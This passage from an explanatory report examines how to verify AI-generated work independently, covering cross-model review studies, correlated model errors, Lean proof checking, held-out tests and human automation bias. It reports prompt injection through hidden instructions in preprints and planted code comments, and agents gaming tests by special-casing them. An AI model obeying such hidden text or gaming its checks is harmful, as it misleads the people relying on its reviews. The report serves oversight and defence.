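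If a model tends to overlook its own errors, a second model should help. Song tested this on 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each, such as wrong facts, internal contradictions and missing functions. Song compared ten review designs, with 90 sessions for each. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

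A program matched each reviewer's findings to the planted errors. The table shows six of the ten designs. The F1 score is high only if a reviewer finds many errors and raises few false alarms.

| Review design | Planted errors found | Findings that match a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the original request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, artefact only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
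| Author's model, fresh context, artefact only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Author's model, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Author's model, second pass in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Of all the designs, only the second pass in the same session differed significantly from fresh-context review, and it was worse. The small gap between same-session and fresh-context review seems to conflict with the large effects Khullar and colleagues found. This may be because the errors came from separate sessions, so the same-session reviewer was not looking at mistakes it had just made.

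Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh-context review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-context reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The 14-percentage-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. On the 29 artefacts that allowed a comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). Song therefore concludes that the experiment does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also differs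 from the author's model, scored no better than the author's model reviewing its own work.

The two reviewers in the mixed pair tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 85 of the 150 errors, but they would have found about 96 if they had missed errors independently. A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two more, which raised the total to 58.0%.

The best design may also depend on the artefact. Fresh-context review had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On tutorials, all six cross-model designs beat all four same-model designs. Song did not test these differences for significance. About 9% of outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge, most often when they flagged features of the author's tools as non-existent.

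The experiment has serious weaknesses, most of which Song describes in detail. During an audit, Song found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that these were real model output, so Song excluded the run, along with 14 failed calls to outside models. The remaining same-model records contain no raw output, and Song describes them as unverified. Three of the four reviews in the main comparison are fresh-context reviews of this kind, so the comparison depends on these unverified records.

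Two further problems could have favoured the outside model. The matching program looks for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted what they found. GPT-5.4 also ran inside a tool that can read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was working in. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but it could still have had access to them. The 56.7% is also the best result among the possible pairings of runs. Other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%, although even that was higher than the best pair of fresh-context reviews.

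For a relying party, the biggest limitation is perhaps that the errors were planted rather than made by the author in ordinary work. Song tried a partial check on public data containing real model mistakes, and there a mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more than two same-model reviews (interval −1.2 to 2.2). The data came from much older models and a different task, so Song treats the result as neither a confirmation nor a refutation.

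### How different is another vendor's model?

Larger studies of naturally occurring errors support cross-model review more strongly. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested models from several families on nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the author model's answers. If 60% of the author model's answers are right, and 75% of those the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

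Verifiers from a different model family produced the largest gains, verifiers from the same family produced smaller ones, and models checking their own answers produced the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking adds so little in newer models partly because these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1–2% for older Llama and Qwen models.

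The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, and whether two models share a developer is a weak guide to how alike their answers are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Pairs did so about 60% of the time on a leaderboard of 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on a leaderboard of 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, having the same developer added only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second.

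So most of the agreement also occurs between models from different companies. In the most striking case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. If B switched from one to the other, it could truthfully report a change of vendor, but its review would be almost unchanged. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

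Similarity affects verdicts as well as answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured it by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On the similarity measure used by Goel and colleagues, two models with unrelated errors score 0 and a pair that always agrees scores 1. The researchers had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the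 small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to catch

A reviewer's value also depends on the author's skill. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions to mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak author, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

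The stronger author in that pair of figures also comes from the same developer as the verifier, so the figures don't separate the effect of the author's strength from that of a shared developer. But in all three subjects, nearly all the verifiers rejected fewer wrong solutions as authors grew stronger, so a shared developer cannot be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that weak authors more often contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A strong author that misses a case early tends to reason consistently from there, and the result looks like a correct solution.

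Suppose that A upgrades its agent, and the share of flawed patches falls from 20% to 8%. If B's reviewer catches 68% of the old agent's errors but only 17% of the new one's, the escape rate rises from 6.4% to 6.6%, so C receives slightly more flawed patches even though A's agent is much better and B has changed nothing. The error rates are invented and the drop in detection is extreme, but B clearly cannot assume that a detection rate it measured on last year's agent holds for the new one.

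### Panels that do the work again

The members of a panel can review the artefact, or they can each do the task without seeing it. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested the second design with four models from different developers. One of them, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared how well several methods selected the right one.

On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the author's model chose a correct solution 30.0% of the time when it scored its own twelve candidates for each problem. Choosing the most common answer among the twelve raised this to 36.7%. Choosing the answer most of the panel had reached raised it to 56.7%, the maximum possible because the other problems had no correct candidate. Solving a problem again is evidently more useful when a different model does it, since Jin and colleagues found that the same model usually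 repeats its error.

A panel fails without warning when every member reaches the same wrong answer. Liu calls the frequency of this event the *shared-error floor*, and in the simplest case it is

floor = sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

Here M is the number of models, p is the chance that a model solves a given problem, and s is the chance that a model's error comes from the most common misconception. The first factor is the chance that, when all M models err, they err in the same way. The second is the share of problems on which they all err. For the four models, the measured floor was 0% on competition mathematics, 3% on graduate-level science questions and 14% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. On MMLU-Pro, C would receive a unanimous but wrong answer from the panel about one time in seven.

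This kind of panel needs answers that are easy to compare. Four correct patches for the refund fault could look quite different, so A would have to compare what they do when they run. Each member must also do the whole task, which costs more than a review.

### Influence through the artefact

A reviewer in a fresh session or from a different vendor doesn't see the author's conversation, but it still has to read the artefact, which the author wrote. The artefact's form can sway the verdict even if the author doesn't intend to mislead. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for which model had written it. Some of the extra length may have been useful content, but an author that learns to please such a judge has an incentive to pad. Comments in code can also influence the reviewer. If A's agent writes above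 its duplicate check that customer and amount together identify a repeated request, the reviewer receives that mistaken assumption along with the code.

Authors can deliberately bias an AI reviewer by hiding instructions in their work. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some research preprints contained instructions telling AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment, in white or very small type that a human reader would miss. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the document under review as one stream of text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. A different vendor's model may be just as vulnerable, since an instruction in plain English is not specific to any one model.

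Someone other than the author can also plant the instruction. Khullar and colleagues put comments in code bases, and these led the authoring models to write insecure patches. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed it in the conversation where it had written it as when it reviewed it in a new conversation. If a reviewer reads the same files as the author, the planted text can reach both, which makes the code base a shared dependency. B can lower the risk by removing comments and invisible text before the review, but this also removes some information that an honest author would want the reviewer to have. The danger is greater where the reviewer's verdict releases the patch automatically.

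### A cheap gain, or just another vendor's name?

One view of this evidence is that using a different model as the reviewer is an inexpensive improvement. It takes one more call, needs no access to anybody's training data, and removes the reviewer's tendency to pass its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues provide the best support for this view, and the result for the mixed pair in Song's experiment also supports it. The argument is strongest when the alternative is self-review in the same session. It is weaker when the outside model is less capable than the author's, or when A could buy two reviews from the strongest model available.

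Ghanem also takes the opposing view, that a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence. Kim and colleagues' results support this directly, because most of the shared error remained when the developers differed. C therefore has good reason to discount a report in which the patch's reviewer is identified only as "a different model". Changing models can still help, because a reviewer whose errors partly overlap with the author's can catch many errors that the author's own model would pass.

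The two views conflict less than they seem to, because A and C have different decisions to make. A capable model from another family is a sensible default when A is choosing who should do its next review. C, however, has to decide how far to trust a verdict, and it cannot tell from the name of B's model how often the reviewer catches errors made by A's current agent.

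## What can tests and proof checkers settle without a model's opinion?

A comment that persuades an AI reviewer has no effect on a compiler, which discards comments before it analyses the code. Names also have little effect on a compiler. Ghanem cites an experiment that tested whether GPT-4, now an old model, could tell if code was vulnerable. Its answer changed in about one case in six after trivial renaming, and in one in four after unrelated library functions were added. Conventional programs that apply fixed rules don't have this weakness.

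Such a program also doesn't get its rules from the public code that trained the model whose work it checks. Ghanem also cites a formal analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Another model might well have accepted those mistakes, but the analyser's rules did not come from the models' training code.

This independence applies only to faults that the rules cover. The table lists four kinds of tool, starting with the one that requires the least trust.

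| Tool | What it does | Errors it can settle | What a relying party must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Checks every step of a proof that a statement is true or that a program has a stated property | Any breach of the stated property, on all inputs | A small checking program, the axioms, the statement and, for software, a mathematical description of how the program runs |
| Compiler | Translates source code into a program that a machine can run | Breaches of the language's rules, such as text where a number belongs | A large program, though usually one with many users |
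| Static analyser | Searches code for known kinds of fault without running it | Some memory errors, unchecked inputs and similar patterns | The analyser, its list of patterns and the shortcuts it takes, which can hide faults |
| Test suite | Runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | Wrong results on those inputs | Whoever chose the inputs and the expected results |

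A verifier that requires little trust isn't necessarily useful. A compiler, for example, would accept company A's flawed refund patch because the patch's duplicate check is valid code.

### A proof that no human has read in full

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. The release consisted of 175,187 files in the language Lean, about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

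Mathematicians used to take far longer to check a proof, and were far less certain of the result. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how twelve referees spent four years on the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were 99% sure of it. The proof's author, Thomas Hales, then began a project to check it by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014.

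Understanding of the new proof is well behind the checking. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Rubinstein's (2026) draft of a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. Strangers could still confirm the theorem because of how Lean divides the work.

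### How Lean checks a proof

An author writes a Lean proof with many shortcuts, including commands that search for the next steps. A large program called the elaborator expands these into a *proof term*, which spells out every step in a very small language. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the proof term. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

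In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If an author applies this function to an object and claims to have proved B, Lean's kernel checks that the object is a proof of A. The whole proof reduces to steps of about this size.

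The kernel therefore needs no information about where the proof came from. If Claude had made a mistake, or the elaborator had expanded a shortcut wrongly, some step would have had the wrong type and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

### What the outsiders checked

Even with a sound kernel, readers can be misled in several ways. Eight days before Alpöge's release, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, listed questions to ask about any such proof, particularly one written by AI. The communities' certificate settles four of them: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean.

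Buzzard uses a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can be wrong. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the statement without an error, even though it can't be proved.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the author did not write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work it was part of. The definition fits on one line: every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or s = 1. Number theorists could compare that with the statement in a textbook.

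Alpöge's release also proves four related statements, including the analogue for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta. These four statements come from the release itself, so outsiders had to read them more carefully, but they are short. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two files contain all the project's claims, and the other 175,185 support them. Rubinstein published all five theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they match the mathematics.

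Compiling the code mostly required a powerful enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof successfully.

To check that the code proved the intended statement, community members wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without a proof. Two tools then confirmed that this statement was identical to the one Alpöge had proved. A person reading the source could miss a difference, because authors can define their own notation in Lean.

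Outsiders also listed the axioms the proof uses. This matters because an author can declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel will accept such a proof because it checks only that conclusions follow from the axioms. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One is the axiom of choice. The other two let statements that imply each other count as equal and let related objects be merged into one.

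The last problem was that a Lean project can contain malicious code, because Lean is a general-purpose programming language. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking an earlier Lean proof, warned that such code anywhere in a project could spoil the verification or destroy files. So the checkers worked from an *export*, a 61.6-gigabyte file that contains the finished proof terms and no executable code. Anyone can download it and check it with a kernel of their choice.

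### How independent were the kernels?

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein compiled its 794 modules, compared the statements and ran six kernels on it, which took five hours. All six accepted the proof. The university's computers did not allow the usual protective sandbox, but Sutherland's runs inside one gave the same result.

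Six acceptances sound like six opinions. The history of the kernels suggests a smaller number.

| Kernel | Language | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's default kernel | C++ | The reference version |
| Lean's "paranoid" kernel | C++ | The reference version with stricter memory handling |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately |
| lean4lean | Lean | Written separately, but runs on Lean's own compiler |
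| con-leche | Lean | Comes with a proof of consistency, also runs on Lean's compiler |
| con-ron | Rust | An AI translation of con-leche |

That is closer to four designs than six. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. But Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still shared faults, which is a reason for caution. The concern is practical because AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean's developers published two accounts of such bugs in August.

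Con-leche addresses this concern with a formal proof instead of an extra vote. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm. Users must still trust the set theory and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron is meant to guard against compiler bugs, because the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

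The checking has an awkward dependency on the author's own model family, Claude. Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, and its consistency proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run several checkers.

This would be damaging if the verdict rested on Claude's judgement, but it came from programs that Claude started and other people can run themselves. Sutherland published the export, the logs and the exact commands, and con-leche can repeat its check in under four minutes on a large machine. A false theorem could survive only if the official kernel had wrongly certified con-leche as consistent and the proof exploited flaws in con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean. Sutherland also recorded that older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on the long proof because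 they did not support one type of definition in it, and he listed this separately from a rejection.

### Tests for the refund patch

Proofs about ordinary software have been rare because they take so much work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls seL4, a small operating-system core whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Langley expects language models to do much of this work, since in principle any proof will do once the statement is right. For now, though, A is much more likely to hand laboratory B a patch with a test suite than one with a proof.

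Suppose every refund request has its own number. A's agent writes the patch and then the first two tests below, on the assumption that requests with the same customer and amount are repeats. B writes the third test from the specification, without seeing the patch.

| Test | Who wrote it | Expected payout | Actual payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request for €20, sent twice | A's agent | €20 | €20 | Pass |
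| Two requests for €20 from one customer, with different numbers | A's agent | €20 | €20 | Pass |
| Two requests for €20 from one customer, with different numbers | B | €40 | €20 | Fail |

The second and third tests use the same input and differ only in their expected result. The agent based its expected result on the same misunderstanding that produced the flaw, so more tests from the agent would make the suite look thorough without exposing the mistake.

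B's test is a *held-out test*, one that the author cannot see while working. An agent that can read the test might pass it by adding a special rule for that one case, without fixing the general fault. Detailed failure reports have a similar effect, because over a few rounds they reveal what the tests check. B should therefore keep some tests back for the final version.

However, hiding a test does not make its writer independent. If B uses a model from the same family as A's agent to write the tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstandings as the agent's work.

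B can also turn the specification into a rule that must hold for every sequence of requests:

total paid = sum of the amounts of all requests with different numbers

A program can generate thousands of sequences, repeat some requests at random and check the rule each time. B doesn't need to think of the awkward case in advance, but it must choose the inputs sensibly. Suppose each trial contains two genuine requests from one customer, with amounts drawn from 10,000 possible values. The amounts will match once in 10,000 trials on average, so 1,000 trials have about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. With only five possible values, the amounts match in one trial in five on average, so the flaw shows up almost at once.

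### Is the tested program the one that C installs?

Shop C installs a program that A compiled, not the source code itself. B's results may not apply to that program if A compiled a different version of the source or if an intruder on A's build machine added something.

A *reproducible build* closes most of this gap. A publishes the source, the build commands and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries. B compiles the source on its own machine and compares the result with A's program bit for bit, usually by comparing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each. If they match, A's machine added nothing that B's machine did not also add. Compilers often write the time or a folder name into their output, which can cause a harmless mismatch, so A has to remove such differences first.

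Other people can compile a Lean project independently because its files record exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries it uses, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild of the Riemann proof on a machine isolated from any network reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the export. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. This ruled out a doctored library in which the familiar definition of the hypothesis meant something else.

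Two matching builds can still both be bad. If A and B use the same compiler, and someone has altered it to insert malicious code, both programs will contain that code. C also needs a way to check that the matching fingerprint came from B, which digital signatures provide.

### When the specification is wrong

All these methods compare an artefact with a specification, but none can establish that the specification is the right one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with such code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

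Even a specialist may find the statement hard to judge. The company Axiom has a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof checker accepted the proof.

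That evidence works better for some mistakes than others. A statement that claims too much, like the faulty version of Fermat, is usually false, and the failure to prove it reveals the error, but a statement that claims too little can be true and easy to prove. For example, A's agent could state that "the library never refunds the same customer the same amount twice" and supply a valid proof that its patch obeys this rule. Every kernel in the table would accept the proof, and C's customers would still lose genuine refunds.

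İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, measured how much a fixed checker can settle on a small industrial task. When engineers set up a machine, they must decide which sensor reading a controller uses and whether its sign is positive or negative. The wrong sign can make the machine oscillate. İşcan had a small language model propose settings from a written requirement, but only a program with a fixed grammar and no learned model could release them. The program released a setting only if it could derive both the sensor reading and its sign from the requirement.

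Of 144 tasks, 48 had no valid answer. The model received 22 of these and confidently invented a setting for 21, all of which the program rejected. The program released 83 settings, all correct, a result compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.5%. A later set of 146 releases included one wrong setting. When İşcan replaced the model with an empty placeholder, the program released the same 83 settings, so the model contributed nothing to them on this benchmark.

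The program was weakest where it relied on information from outside the text. Only 13 of the 96 answerable requirements contained both facts in a form it could read. For the others, it could prompt the user for a missing fact, so at least 70 of the 83 releases relied on a user's answer. In the main test, those answers were always right. When İşcan then supplied wrong answers, the program released the resulting setting in 169 of 431 cases (39%). It could reject a wrong answer only where the requirement independently contradicted it.

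There is a good case for writing the specification first and leaving AI review until last. If A's staff decide what counts as a repeated refund before the agent starts, B can turn that decision into tests and rules that run without anyone's opinion. An AI reviewer that reads the code with no specification has to compare it with its own expectations, which the code's author may share. After the fixed checks have run, the reviewer can look for what they leave out. It may point out, for example, that the specification doesn't mention partial refunds. Whoever has authority over the specification then decides whether a second partial refund on the same order counts as a new request.

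## When does a human reviewer add an independent check?

A person usually decides on partial refunds. Companies also rely on people to review an AI system's output and catch errors that other models miss. They often assume that a person is independent of the machine by default.

Some evidence suggests that a human reviewer is less likely than a second AI to repeat an AI reviewer's criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI, and 3.4% for two humans. But these figures don't measure how often reviewers miss the same problems, and they don't compare reviewers with an AI author.

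Ghanem also expects people and models to err differently, because they learn in different ways from different data. He cites research in which inputs altered to fool a model measurably affected people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less than they affected the model. That research concerns deliberate attacks, so it may be weak evidence about ordinary mistakes in a refund rule. Ghanem adds that a badly organised review can easily destroy a person's independence from the model.

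### Seeing the machine's answer first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Anchoring* is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgement. Both can affect an engineer at laboratory B who reads an AI review that reports no problems before reading the refund patch.

Suppose the AI reviewer misses 30% of flawed patches, the engineer working alone misses 40%, and B holds back a patch if either objects. If they miss flaws independently, 12% of flawed patches pass. Now suppose that half the time the engineer adopts the AI's verdict without really checking the patch. The engineer will then miss 70% of the flaws that the AI missed, and 21% of flawed patches will pass. Adding an equally skilled engineer now reduces the share of flawed patches that pass by 9 percentage points instead of 18.

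The main experiments are older than today's AI agents, and Ghanem summarises three of them. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and training and instructions did little to prevent it. People stopped checking automation that was reliably right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. In a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on a machine's answer when they had to form their own judgement before seeing it.

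None of these experiments measured quite what B needs to know. Perry's participants, for example, were writing code with the assistant's help, not reviewing a finished patch. Ghanem predicts that a reviewer's coincident-failure ratio with an AI author will be higher when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first, but nobody has tested this directly. The older work gives good reason to expect the effect but doesn't establish its size.

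The remedy is for B's engineer to reach a verdict before opening the AI review. The engineer would work out from the specification what should happen in several refund situations, then read the patch and record a verdict. The engineer could still change the verdict after reading the review, but B would keep both versions and could count how often the AI's opinion corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one. This takes longer, because the engineer can't use the AI's findings to decide where to look. The patch can still influence the engineer because it reflects its author's assumptions, but working out the expected results before reading it helps with that.

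### What happens to review when output doubles

Judging first takes time, and reviewers have less of it when AI writes the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per engineer. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

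The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to a starting volume of 100 changes, so its figures are approximate.

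| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern suggests that most of the extra work received little attention.

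Review also became slower. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. These changes received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show that reviewers read these changes more closely.

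Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the missing human attention, or human review had never caught many of the faults that lead to a revert. However, developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault. If a fault blocks a refund and the shopper gives up, the code history won't show it. The number of bug fixes per developer also grew faster than the number of changes overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out slower damage.

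Shop C could therefore learn very little from being told that "a person approved this patch." Ghanem suggests several ways to find out whether people are still checking. B can slip patches with known flaws into the queue and record how many the engineer catches, which also helps keep the engineer alert. It can also compare the time spent on each patch with the time a competent review needs, and how often the engineer overrules the AI with how often the AI is wrong. For example, if the AI reviewer is wrong about one patch in twenty, an engineer who has not overruled it once in a thousand patches is not reviewing them.

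### A screening trial in which readers saw the AI's score

A large trial in Swedish breast screening seems to contradict the advice to hide the AI's assessment from the human reviewer. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added those diagnosed later, between screening rounds or within two years.

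| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared later (calculated from rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

AI-supported reading found a larger share of the cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in later cancers was not statistically significant.

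Under the trial's protocol, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scoring below 10, and two read each one scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score before they began. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots on the image, but the radiologists turned these marks on only after a first reading without them. That first reading was therefore independent of the AI's view of where a cancer might be, but not of its view of how likely one was.

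Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the score early, to make use of the bias it would introduce. Readers who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations should raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring examinations should help them miss fewer cancers.

The readers were told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they called back only 38.9% of them. This is good evidence that they did not blindly trust the AI's alarms. Blind trust in a reassuring score is the greater danger. It would show up as more cancers appearing later, and the trial showed no such increase. However, Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could develop over time if people come to see AI reading as safe.

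So competence can outweigh a loss of independence. A capable AI and a radiologist who had seen its score did better than two radiologists without it. The two radiologists weren't fully independent either, because the second could see the first's assessment. But the trial had no group in which the AI's score stayed hidden throughout, so it doesn't show whether seeing the score helped or did harm that the AI's skill outweighed.

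*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that did keep the AI's results from the radiologists. There, an AI and one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, compared with 29% more in the trial above. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that reports both results, advises against pooling them because the trials asked different questions, so the gap is not good evidence that hiding the score loses most of the benefit.

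The Swedish researchers could also establish competence, because biopsies and a cancer registry eventually showed which verdicts were wrong. B usually has no comparable evidence. It needs a record of which patches turned out to be flawed before it can argue that its AI reviewer is good enough to justify showing engineers the verdict first.

### What a sample can detect

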